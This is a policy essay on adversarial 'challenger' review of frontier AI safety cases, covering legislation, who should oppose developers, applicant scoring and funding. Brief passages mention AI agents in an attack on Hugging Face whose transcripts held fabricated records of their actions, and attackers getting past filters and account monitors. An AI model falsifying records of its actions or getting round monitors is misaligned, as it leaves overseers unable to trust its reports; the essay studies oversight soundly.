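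Conditions suit AI systems because a developer can often change who has access or which safeguards are running without withdrawing the product. They also give a judge another option when a risk case is only partly convincing. But someone has to check that the developer keeps to them, because unmonitored conditions have little more force than advice.

A block is the only effect that reliably stops a developer that disagrees with the ruling. Liability and bad publicity come afterwards, and neither undoes a catastrophe. But a developer facing a possible block has more at stake, so it will spend more to win the review and will probably go to court if it loses.

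Under Anthropic's proposal, an agency could act if the developer had not completed the required reports or evaluations, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. It could also act if the developer's own risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. Remedies would include fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer fixes the problem and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

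One optional safeguard against overreach would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of risk. A challenger's risk case would then have no legal force unless the evaluator adopted its conclusions. A legislature that wanted an adversarial contest would have to add the judge's ruling to the grounds on which the agency may act.

The FRONTIER Act would allow models to be blocked only in emergencies. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could request an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

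Of these proposals, that hearing is the closest to a contested review, since one side argues that the system is dangerous and the other answers. But it takes place only after the government has acted, and the government has to show that the system is "dangerous", not just that its safety is "not proved".

| Proposal | Who examines the system | Can government stop a release? | Status in early December 2026 |
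|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | For the largest developers, a licensed verification organization | Only in an emergency | Bill under revision |
| Anthropic's framework | An independent evaluator, or eventually a government agency | Yes, under some of its options | Company proposal |
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | No | Company proposal |

### Where a challenger could fit into existing law

NPR reported in September 2026 that no law requires developers to use third-party evaluators. Executives of leading AI companies had just signed a voluntary pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. An appointed opponent is a different role from either, and Kodama and Chen do not list it among the duties in California's SB 53 or the EU's Code of Practice.

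The EU comes closest to providing what a challenger would need. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models that pose systemic risk to adversarially test, or red-team, their own systems. The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show compliance with the Act, adds independent external evaluators. It recommends giving them at least 20 business days of access before release and says they may need a version of the model with minimal safeguards. Developers that don't sign must show compliance another way. Signatories can skip the external evaluation for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer", a claim that a challenger might want to dispute.

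The Act also lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Before deciding whether to take enforcement action, the Commission could ask one of them to write a risk case and require the developer to reply. This might not require a new law, although an expert in that role would normally be expected to stay neutral.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and makes the framework's commitments legally binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer committed to a contested review in its framework, the state could fine it for skipping one. This would need no new legislation, but a developer would have to volunteer and not drop the commitment later.

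In September 2026, California added one law that sets standards for independent verification organizations and another that creates a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Governor Gavin Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether evaluators should work inside the leading companies and what counts as an adequate audit. The registry could help a regulator find challengers, though many evaluators depend on developers for contracts and access.

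New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but requires more detailed frameworks, which would give a challenger more specific claims to attack. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An auditor's findings would be a good starting point for a risk case, but a yearly audit could arrive months after the developer had replaced the version it describes. If Connecticut, which passed a broad AI law (SB 5) in 2026, pilots independent verification organizations, it could cheaply test the use of a challenger by assigning one to some of the reviews and comparing the flaws found with and without one.

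Congress could block these state experiments. As introduced on 23 July 2026, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning third-party audits and independent verification of catastrophic risk, which would probably rule out a state contest. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its two lead sponsors, has since proposed letting stronger state laws survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported on 29 November that Trahan had released a summary of the change but not the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not signed on to the revisions and that she may go ahead without him. The bill lapses in January unless Congress passes it first, so its sponsors would probably have to start again with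 a new version.

If the bill returns, its verification organizations would be the natural place to add a challenger. Each of the largest developers would have to retain a verification organization, which creates a conflict of interest. An organization could lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This partly offsets the conflict by giving the organization a reason to record every weakness it finds.

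However, the bill's test for adequate protection is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so the two sides could end up arguing about medical research and economic growth as well as whether a filter works. A judge would do better with a narrower question, such as whether the safeguards keep a particular risk below a stated level.

### Approving a system that keeps changing

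Depp, writing for the Committee for Justice, objects to approval in principle. He argues that no finite set of tests can show how a changing system will behave with every user, tool and prompt, so governments should not treat results from one point in time as a "permission slip". He wants continuous testing and correction, with no official empowered to refuse a release.

The attack on Hugging Face is good evidence for his premise. The outside investigators found fabricated records of the agents' actions in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. They spent six days on site and used roughly $400,000 of donated computing credits, but reached only preliminary conclusions.

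But a developer that releases a system is also relying on a finite set of tests. Someone has to decide on incomplete evidence, and Depp's argument does not show that it should always be the developer. His separate argument for letting developers decide is that large companies can absorb the cost of approval while smaller rivals cannot. This is a real problem, although a rule could exempt developers that spend less than a set amount, as the heavier tiers of the FRONTIER Act do.

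A regulator can also limit an approval to one version of a system, with named safeguards and a defined group of users, for a set period, and list the events that will reopen it. This is a much narrower judgment than declaring the system safe. The FRONTIER Act already puts an expiry date on its emergency orders, and a regulator could do the same with approvals. Anthropic proposes that developers publish a risk report at least every six months, and each report would be a convenient occasion to decide whether an approval should continue.

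Reopening an approval works only if the developer can still withdraw or change the system. Once the developer has published a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, and Khan notes that the developer can no longer observe incidents. A decision to publish weights therefore needs a full adversarial review beforehand.

Depp also worries that companies will cite approval as a defense when people harmed by their systems sue them. A statute can prevent this by stating that approval gives no protection from liability. Anthropic takes the same position on compliance with its own framework.

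### Twenty updates in a year

Suppose a developer ships 20 updates a year and each full contest takes 40 working days. Contesting all of a year's updates would take one panel 800 working days, or more than three years, so the regulator needs a rule for deciding which updates get a full contest.

Under one such rule, an update goes to a full contest if it makes the system materially more dangerous in a covered risk area, or if the developer could not reverse it. An update that affects only one step of the safety case goes to a short contest of ten working days. For anything else, the developer files a notice explaining why neither contest applies.

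In this example, two updates need a full contest, a much more capable model in January and the publication of an older model's weights in September. Four others go to a short contest: the developer relaxes its biology filter for hospitals, lets customers fine-tune the model, allows it to run code unsupervised for several hours, and replaces its account monitor after attackers get around it. The remaining 14 are bug fixes, new languages and similar changes.

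The six contests take 120 working days. Five developers with similar years would need 600, which three panels could handle. Ten days may be enough for one question if the challenger already knows the model from the full contest, but it would be far too short to examine an unfamiliar system.

A developer could try to avoid a full contest by splitting a large change into small ones. Suppose the rule requires a full contest whenever a model's score on a biology test rises by at least 10 percentage points, and the developer ships five updates that each add 3 points. If the regulator compares each update with the one before, none triggers a full contest, even though the score has risen by 15 points. If it compares each update with the last version that went through a full contest, the fourth update triggers one, at 12 points.

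The developer could also file a notice for an update that should have gone to a contest. If the regulator checks three of the 14 notices at random, it has about a 21% chance of catching any one misfiled update. If avoiding the delay is worth $10 million to the developer, the fine would have to be about $47 million to make misfiling unprofitable. The maximum fine for a violation under SB 53 is only $1 million. The FRONTIER Act's penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day would take about 47 days to reach the required amount. Reading all 14 notices would be simpler for the regulator and should cost much less than holding another contest.

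## Choosing who argues against the developer

Six candidates could realistically argue against the developer: a separate team inside the regulator, a permanent public advocate, a contracted evaluation group, members of the public the system could affect, a rival developer, and an insurer. None has everything the job needs. The people who know frontier systems best often have ties to the companies that build them, and people without such ties usually lack that knowledge or the legal right to see the evidence.

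| Candidate | Expertise | Motive | Legal standing | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team inside the regulator | Good, if the regulator can recruit | Professional pride, weaker if superiors want a quick approval | Full access to the regulator's file | Head of the regulator |
| Public advocate | Depends on its budget for experts | Its mandate | A statute can grant documents, a hearing and appeals | Elected officials |
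| Contracted evaluators | Strong on testing | Fees and reputation, but they may want work from developers | Whatever the contract or a statute grants | Whoever hires them |
| Affected public | Knows how people really use the system | Strong and sincere | None without a statute | Their own members, if organised |
| Rival developer | The strongest | Slowing a competitor | Could complain, but should not see trade secrets | Its shareholders |
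| Insurer | Good on losses, weaker on models | Avoiding claims | Whatever its policy grants | Its shareholders and its own regulator |

### A team inside the regulator

In 2002 the EU's Court of First Instance overturned three European Commission decisions to block mergers. According to Levy (2005), in *Mario Monti's Legacy in EC Merger Control*, the main complaint about the Commission's process was that the same officials assessed the evidence, built the case against a merger, decided whether they had proved it, and proposed the outcome. Some critics wanted judges to make the decision, as they do in the United States. Monti, the competition commissioner, wanted the Commission to keep that power, so he added internal checks. Agence Europe's *Commission adopts merger regulation reform* reported that one of these was a panel of experienced officials to scrutinise the investigators' conclusions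 in every in-depth merger case. The Lawyer's *Marriage vows* called it the "devil's advocate panel".

The European Commission's *Proceedings for the application of Articles 101 and 102 TFEU* (2021) describes how such panels work in antitrust cases. Reviewers get the whole file and can question the investigators. The panel can then ask for more work, tell the investigators to drop some objections, recommend abandoning the case, or endorse it unchanged. The companies take no part, and the Commission discloses neither the reviewers' names nor their recommendations.

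Outsiders therefore cannot count how often a panel changed anything. Levy, a lawyer who practises before the Commission, wrote that early experience suggested the panels had restored some internal oversight. The first decision under the full set of reforms cleared a merger of the Sony and BMG record businesses in 2004. According to Taylor, the court annulled the decision in 2006 because the Commission had not substantiated the central point of its argument. But WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice Overturns CFI's Impala Judgment* records that the EU's highest court reversed the annulment in 2008, so the case is weak evidence for or against the panels.

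Critics at the time were more worried about the structure. The Centre for European Reform's *A credible competition process* objected that an internal panel left the Commission as prosecutor, judge and jury. A House of Lords committee (2003) thought the panel was a step in the right direction, but also wanted the Commission to divide responsibility for the initial and in-depth stages of a case. WilmerHale's *After Three Losses, Super Mario Strikes Back* warned of more bureaucracy and power struggles. ERT, a group of large European companies, still objected in *EU Merger Control* (2021) that merging firms could not see or use the Commission's internal checks, and asked for a chance to address the decision-maker directly in complex cases.

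These panels also differed from a challenger because they tested the regulator's own reasoning, which courts had found too weak to justify blocking mergers. An AI regulator's team would need to attack the developer's reasoning, and the regulator's too if its staff wanted to approve the system. A team with full access to the file could start quickly and cheaply, but it would struggle to oppose an approval that its own superiors favoured.

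The Commission's Hearing Officers, who protect companies' procedural rights, are a better model for independence. They work outside the competition department, and the Commission publishes their final report alongside its decision. An internal challenger should have the same separation, and the regulator should publish the challenger's risk case.

### A permanent public advocate

American electricity regulation offers a more independent arrangement, and much better data. A utility that wants to raise prices argues its case before a state commission. *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2013) reports that since the early 1970s, 33 states have created publicly funded consumer advocates who can argue against the utility. An advocate receives everything the utility files, can present its own witnesses, and can appeal to the state courts. The average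 office had 10 to 15 staff and a budget of $1–2 million in 2009.

A 2006 case in Illinois shows what an advocate can add. Commonwealth Edison wanted $337 million more a year, based on an 11% return on equity (the profit it may earn on shareholders' money). The advocate's expert used a different valuation method and argued for a much lower return. The commission's own neutral staff recommended 10.19%. The commissioners did not adopt the advocate's figure, but they commented on the value of its approach and allowed 10.045%, less than their staff had recommended.

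Fremeth and colleagues then looked for the same effect in 1,349 rate reviews between 1980 and 2007. The average allowed return was 13.5%, and states with an advocate allowed about 0.45 percentage points less than states without one. For an average utility, the difference came to $7.9 million a year, or 3.7% of its operating income. Advocates have no vote, so any influence must come from what they argue or from what utilities expect them to argue.

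States that create advocates may simply be tougher on utilities. To reduce this problem, the researchers controlled for fixed differences between states, so the estimate depends heavily on states that created an advocate during the period. A second method, which used the presence of a state ombudsman to predict whether a state had an advocate, gave a larger effect of 0.83 points. The evidence that advocates change decisions is therefore fairly good. The study does not show whether advocates improve decisions, because a return can be too low as well as too high and the researchers did not measure which decisions were right.

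Utilities were also 14 percentage points less likely to face a review in a given year if their state had an advocate, a large difference given that they faced one in only about 28% of years overall. Fremeth and colleagues think utilities postponed requests that they expected an advocate to fight, and controlled their costs more tightly to need fewer increases. An AI developer that expects serious opposition might similarly fix a weak safeguard before filing. It might also split up an update to avoid a review altogether.

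Advocates had their largest effect on how costs were split between businesses and households. In states with advocates, businesses paid more and households less, which saved a household about $42 a year compared with having no advocate, although that figure rests on only three states that created advocates after 1990. Lower returns saved a household about $6 a year. Governors or attorneys general appoint most of these advocates, and Fremeth and colleagues had predicted that they would favour residential customers, who vote. An AI advocate appointed in a similar way might give more attention to risks that voters notice, such as deepfakes, than to a small chance of a catastrophe, so its statute should name the risks it has to cover.

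The office would also need protection from extra duties. Katz and Schneider (2023) report that consumer advocates now attend working groups, legislative hearings and press conferences as well as formal cases. Ten or fifteen people cannot do all that and also scrutinize a frontier safety case. The office would also need a far larger budget than a consumer advocate has, because testing these models is expensive.

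### Members of the public and rival companies

NCEP's *Public Utilities Commissions and Consumer Advocates* explains that states created consumer advocates partly because individual customers could not realistically take part in such complex proceedings. Allowing everyone to participate does not solve this problem. In Ontario, which had no public advocate, large industrial and commercial organisations dominated consumer representation, according to Ivey Business School's *Consumer Advocacy in Ontario's Energy Sector* (2016).

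American nuclear licensing lets citizens oppose a company directly. Under the Atomic Energy Act, anyone whose interests a reactor licence may affect can request a hearing and join it as a party. Living near the plant is usually enough to qualify. But opponents have to raise a specific dispute and support it with facts or expert opinion, and since the early 1990s Congress has barred the Nuclear Regulatory Commission from paying their costs.

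Citizen intervenors' best-known success came in 1972 and 1973, over the emergency cooling systems meant to stop a reactor core from melting. Intervenors had raised the issue in so many licensing cases that the Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, held one hearing for the whole industry. They had a right to take part but needed physicists to know what to ask, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded at MIT, helped them question witnesses. Some of the commission's own safety researchers turned out to doubt the official calculations. At the end of 1973 the commission tightened its rules, lowering the maximum temperature allowed for the metal around the fuel from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit.

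Standing is harder to decide for AI than for a plant, because an AI catastrophe could affect people anywhere and distance can't determine who qualifies. Legal scholars cited by Fremeth and colleagues also warn that wide participation can delay a decision and distract an agency from the important issues. It makes more sense to let the public submit evidence and have a public advocate decide what to use. For example, a hospital pharmacist who has seen patients misuse a chatbot may know something that no evaluator has thought to test.

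A rival developer would have the opposite strengths. Its engineers know which shortcuts are tempting because they have faced the same choices. EU competition law gives competitors a real role. The OECD's *Competition Law and Policy in the European Union* explains that a company that formally complains of a breach of the general competition rules becomes a party and can seek court review. Rivals can also challenge merger decisions in court. Impala, which Simpson Thacher describes as an association of 2,500 independent music companies, appealed against the Commission's 2004 decision on Sony/BMG. It persuaded one court that the Commission's reasoning was inadequate, and the dispute was still running in 2008.

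Levy reports a concern that the Commission, short of staff, had relied too much on competitors' testimony and believed it too readily. A rival AI developer wants to delay the product, but it also won't want to discredit a testing method it uses itself or argue for a standard it will have to meet next year. Rivals would still make useful witnesses, provided the challenger checks their claims and they never see the developer's confidential files.

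### Contracted evaluators and insurers

Evaluation groups already test frontier models, so they could start sooner than a new public office. But most are used to confirming safety claims. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm such claims, build confidence in them and add expertise. Evaluation groups may need new instructions, and perhaps new staff, before they can argue that a claim is wrong.

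Evaluators also depend on the access they get. Experts at a workshop Princeton CITP helped run called for legal protections for outside evaluators. A challenger would need at least as much protection, because it sets out to embarrass the developer.

An insurer has a financial reason to look for danger, but only for losses up to its policy limit, and it knows more about pricing losses than about how models fail. It is therefore better suited to supplying information and pressure than to arguing the case against the developer.

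The most promising arrangement is a permanent public advocate with a statutory right to documents and enough money to hire evaluators for each case. Until a legislature can create such an office, a regulator that needs a challenger could start with an internal team that publishes its work.

### Does the challenger have to mean it?

Any of these bodies could assign someone to argue against the developer, whether or not that person agrees with the case. Experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth suggest that assigned critics are in some ways less effective than critics who believe what they argue.

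Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. The participants favored a low award and learned that other members of their group did too. In some groups, one member argued for a high award. Participants heard either that this was the member's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked the member to argue for it, but the arguments were word for word the same. When participants then listed their thoughts about the case, those who had faced the assigned critic mostly came up with further reasons for the view they already held.

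One possible explanation is that nobody knew what the assigned critic really believed. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested this with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real view was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to agree with it. This time the researchers counted the solutions that groups produced and rated their quality. Groups with a sincere dissenter did better than groups with any of the three devil's advocates.

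The result for the third kind matters most here, because that critic held the view. Simply telling people that the critic was playing a part seems to have weakened the effect. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that one cannot really argue with someone who is pretending.

Assigned critics are still better than none. Roberto (2012) reports an experiment in which groups with an appointed devil's advocate did much better at solving a mystery than groups without one. This is consistent with Nemeth's finding, since she compared assigned critics with sincere dissenters rather than with no critic. *Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract in Business Standard, recommends finding people who sincerely favour different solutions, or experts with different knowledge, before appointing anyone to dissent.

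The laboratory tasks measured how dissent affects the thinking of other people in a group, but much of a challenger's work in a contested review is finding evidence. A prompt that gets past a filter works regardless of what its author believes. Sincerity should matter more when the judge weighs an argument, or when the challenger decides whether to keep investigating after a plausible reply.

A regulator should therefore look for people who already doubted the kind of argument the developer is making, and check this against what they wrote before the job was advertised. It should let them choose their own objections. In the risk case, they could also mark which objections they think should decide the outcome and which they raise only for completeness, so that the judge doesn't have to guess.

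Sincere doubt can be too broad, however. Someone who thinks no frontier system should ever be released has nothing to learn from this safety case. The best applicants doubt a specific step in it and can describe a result that would change their mind.

### One challenger or several

A single challenger is simpler to manage, but it will have blind spots. Suppose a fully funded team has a 40% chance of finding a given flaw. Two such teams working independently would have a 64% chance, at twice the cost. If the regulator instead splits one budget between them and each team's chance falls to 25%, their combined chance is about 44%, barely better than one fully funded team. The second team adds almost nothing if it has the same training as the first and misses the same things.

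The regulator will usually do better with one lead challenger and a mixed group of specialists. For the pathogen filter described earlier, the group would need:

- a microbiologist who can tell which answers would really help a novice
- someone skilled at getting past filters
- someone who has run fraud or abuse monitoring
- a statistician
- someone who can follow a safety case from its evidence to its conclusion

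The lead needs to understand all five subjects well enough to notice when a small weakness in the filter and another in the monitoring combine into a serious one. Two separately funded challengers make sense for the largest decisions, if the regulator can pay for both properly and choose teams with different methods.

Finding these people will be difficult. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance, the practice of checking AI systems, as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Tech Policy Press's *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls the current landscape for independent assessment unsustainable. The European think tank interface wants the EU and its member states to support a market for third-party assessment with grants and competitions so that capacity keeps up with demand. That should help eventually, but not in time for a regulator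 that already has a case scheduled.

Temporary appointments would be quicker. When the European Commission wanted stronger economic analysis after its court defeats, it created a chief economist's unit of about ten specialists, all with doctorates. According to the OECD's review, the chief economist and half the unit came from outside the Commission on temporary contracts. An AI regulator could likewise hire people from universities and evaluation groups on temporary contracts.

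Adversarial review will probably need former employees of the developers too. Banning them all would exclude many of the people who know where to look. A narrower rule could bar them from reviewing their former employer's systems for, say, two years, but let them challenge other companies immediately.

### How challengers fail

Some challengers will make only a token effort. In their risk cases, they repeat limitations that the developer has already admitted. They run few tests of their own and drop an objection as soon as the developer replies, even if the reply doesn't address it. This is more likely when a challenger faces the same developer several times a year and wants to stay on good terms. A regulator can check for it by counting the points in the risk case that aren't in the developer's own list of limitations.

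A challenger that opposes everything is easier to spot. It gives every objection the same weight, never concedes a point, and cannot name any evidence that would satisfy it. The judge learns nothing from its objections, because it would have objected just as strongly to a sound step. The developer also spends time answering weak points, which leaves less time for the strong ones.

Narrow expertise is the hardest failure to detect, because the resulting risk case may be excellent on the topics it covers. A team of biologists might write eighty pages on the filter and ignore that the same model can run code unsupervised for hours. The regulator can find such gaps by marking every objection on a diagram of the safety case and looking for whole branches without a mark. Those branches may be sound, but the challenger should have to state that it examined them.

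### Choosing between three applicants

A regulator can test for all of these failures before it appoints anyone. It would first exclude applicants who have a current contract with the developer or a financial stake in it. The remaining applicants would state in writing which kinds of safety argument they doubt and what would change their minds, and attach anything they have published on the subject.

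Each applicant would then get five days with an invented safety case. It might have 22 steps, of which ten are sound and twelve contain planted flaws, with three each in biology, filters, monitoring and statistics. After the applicants submit their objections, the regulator would send each of them four replies from the imaginary developer. Two would answer the objection properly, and two would only appear to. A good challenger would drop the objections that had been properly answered and keep pressing the other two.

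Finding flaws is worth 40 points, and the other three tests are worth 20 each. The three invented applicants are Northgate, a commercial testing firm; Tamar, a university biosecurity group; and Stillwater, a campaign against frontier AI.

| Test | Northgate | Tamar | Stillwater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found, of 12 | 6 (20 points) | 4 (13 points) | 9 (30 points) |
| Sound steps left alone, of 10 | 9 (18 points) | 10 (20 points) | 1 (2 points) |
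| Areas with at least one flaw found, of 4 | 3 (15 points) | 2 (10 points) | 4 (20 points) |
| Replies handled correctly, of 4 | 2 (10 points) | 4 (20 points) | 2 (10 points) |
| Total | 63 | 63 | 62 |

The applicants have almost identical totals but performed very differently. Stillwater found the most flaws because it attacked nearly everything, including nine of the ten sound steps. It also refused to drop any objection, so it wrongly rejected the two replies that were adequate. Northgate got the same mark on replies by accepting all four. Tamar judged every reply correctly, but three of the four flaws it found were in biology.

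The regulator should therefore set minimum marks as well as adding up points. If an applicant must leave at least seven sound steps alone and handle at least three replies correctly, only Tamar qualifies. Its written statement also supports the choice. Two years earlier, Tamar had published a paper doubting that biology filters would hold up against patient users, and it named a trial that would change its mind.

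Tamar still cannot cover the whole safety case, so the regulator appoints it to lead and hires two Northgate engineers to work under it. Northgate had found all three filter flaws, as well as two in statistics (one of which Tamar also found) and one in monitoring. The combined team would therefore have found nine of the twelve flaws while attacking only one sound step. The team is still weak on monitoring, so the regulator recruits a specialist from a bank's fraud department.

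Stillwater found the two monitoring flaws that the others missed. The regulator invites Stillwater to submit written evidence, and Tamar decides which of its points belong in the risk case.

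## Paying the challenger and protecting its independence

A challenger that meets every requirement when it is appointed can still be lenient with a developer that pays its fees or decides whether it gets the next job. A legislature therefore has to decide where the challenger's funding comes from, and what the developer, the regulator and later governments can do to a challenger they dislike.

There are five realistic sources of money, and each has a different weakness.

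| Who pays | When the challenger gets the money | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, directly | During the review | Rewards leniency |
| All developers, through a levy that the regulator pools | Before the review | The regulator can withhold it |
| The company under review, through an award for a useful contribution | Months after the decision | The challenger carries the cost and may never recover it |
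| The government, through a standing grant | Every year | The legislature can cut it or attach conditions |
| An insurer that covers the developer's losses | While the policy runs | The insurer has little interest in losses above the policy limit |

### When the audited company pays

Environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provide good evidence of the effects of having companies pay for their own scrutiny. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran there with the state's pollution regulator.

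Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with a high potential for pollution to hire a private firm to measure their emissions three times a year. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report. But a plant could buy an audit for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), while the visits and laboratory tests for a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

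The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned at random.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
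- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

The other plants went on choosing and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers sent the colleges to back-check a sample of these plants too, and found that the auditors' readings were often false. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' particle readings were just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with 19% of the back-check readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

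The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants that weren't paying them. So the improvement did not come from the more honest firms volunteering for the experiment. Some cheating continued, since 39% of particle readings under the new system still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of back-check readings.

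About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

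Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed, but they argue that each needs the others. If auditors earn more but nobody checks their readings, a plant can still pay for a false report on the side. If plants choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking readings. Weaker evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus had its own effect. The pollution auditors reported jumped when the bonus began, but the researchers had not randomised its timing.

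Gujarat had some advantages that an AI regulator would lack. Two readings from the same chimney should roughly agree, so a back-check can show whether an auditor's reading was accurate. An AI regulator can check only some of a challenger's findings by repeating the test, such as a prompt that gets past a filter. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms. If an AI regulator has only three qualified challengers, random assignment will stop a developer from picking the most lenient one, but the developer will still meet all three often enough to offer favours. Honest reports in Gujarat also had consequences. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had disconnected the electricity or water of about one plant in ten. A purely advisory review would give a developer much less reason to respond.

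### Pooling the money

A levy on developers would copy Gujarat's central pool. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, wants companies and governments to pool money for evaluators, and that Anthropic has endorsed the idea.

The levy should depend on a developer's revenue. If a developer paid for each contest, it could save money by splitting an update into smaller ones that wouldn't trigger a contest. The statute should also fix the budget for each type of contest and the payment dates. Otherwise, a regulator that wants to approve a system quickly could withhold money from a challenger that is delaying approval.

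In the economic model behind the case for advocates, a challenger is paid only if the decision goes its way, which makes it work hard but also tempts it to press objections it knows to be weak. A flat fee removes that temptation but also reduces effort. Gujarat's second year suggests combining a flat fee that covers the full cost of the work with a bonus that depends on how well a random sample of the challenger's findings holds up when another team checks it. The most accurate Gujarat auditors earned 50% more than the least accurate. A smaller difference might be wise for AI, because the checks would be less reliable.

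### Awards and grants

California's Public Utilities Commission can order a utility to reimburse a consumer or environmental group that opposed it, if the group made a "substantial contribution" to the commission's decision. The group must first show that taking part would otherwise cause it financial hardship. After the decision, it submits its hours and expenses, and the utility pays the approved amount and recovers it from customers. Awards total millions of dollars a year.

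This discourages groups from joining a case only to repeat what others have said. But a group has to finance its case until the award arrives, and the commission has often missed its 75-day deadline for ruling on claims. The group may also get nothing. Suppose a challenger spends $2 million on a frontier AI case and has a 60% chance of an award that covers its costs. It would lose $800,000 on average, and would need an award of about $3.3 million to break even on average. The commission that decided the case also judges whether a contribution was useful, which puts a group that attacked the commission's reasoning in an awkward position.

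Awards are therefore a poor way to fund the lead challenger, but they suit outsiders who bring one good piece of evidence. A campaign group that finds a flaw in the developer's monitoring could claim its costs afterwards, so the regulator wouldn't have to guess in advance which groups deserve money.

Nevada had steadier funding when it fought the federal government's plan to bury nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain. Under a 1982 law, nuclear power companies paid a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour into a waste fund, and part of the money went to Nevada as grants to review the government's work. The Energy Department refused to fund independent studies by the state, but in 1985 a federal appeals court ruled that it had to pay for them. Nevada could therefore keep experts working on the subject for decades. After the department applied for a licence in 2008, the state filed more than 200 objections,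 and the licensing boards accepted most of them for a hearing. The government abandoned the project before the boards ruled on the objections, so nobody knows how many would have succeeded.

This arrangement was weak because Congress set the grant each year. Congress barred Nevada from spending the money on lobbying or lawsuits, and for 2004 it gave the state $1 million, while the project received more than $500 million. Nevada went to court for more and lost. Citizens who oppose reactor licences are worse off, because Congress has barred the Nuclear Regulatory Commission from paying any of their costs. A hostile legislature can limit or deny funding to any challenger that depends on annual appropriations, so the proceeds of an AI levy should go to the challenger's budget automatically.

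### Making an insurer pay for mistakes

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (July 2026) against bills that would let developers choose and pay the independent verification organizations that certify them. Weil proposes that insurers scrutinise developers instead.

Weil compares verification organizations with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies that issued securities chose which agency would rate them, so the agencies were under pressure to be lenient. Supporters of verification organizations reply that government can revoke the licence of any that grades too easily. Weil answers that government would outsource the work because it lacks the expertise it would need to spot lenient grading. A 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, supports the comparison.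 It examined two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

Weil would require developers to buy liability insurance. Insurers would have a reason to judge the danger accurately, because they would pay out too much in claims if they underestimated it and lose the client if they overestimated it. Their money would be at risk throughout the policy, so they would also have a reason to keep watching the developer, and they could make cover conditional on fixing a problem. Weil's model is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund to rate cars because they pay for the harm cars cause. Weil points out that Underwriters Laboratories, the product-testing organization that supporters of verification organizations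 prefer to cite, began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when buildings burned. Government would only set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay. Policies would run for a year at a time, with a new assessment if the developer started a new frontier training run or published a model's weights.

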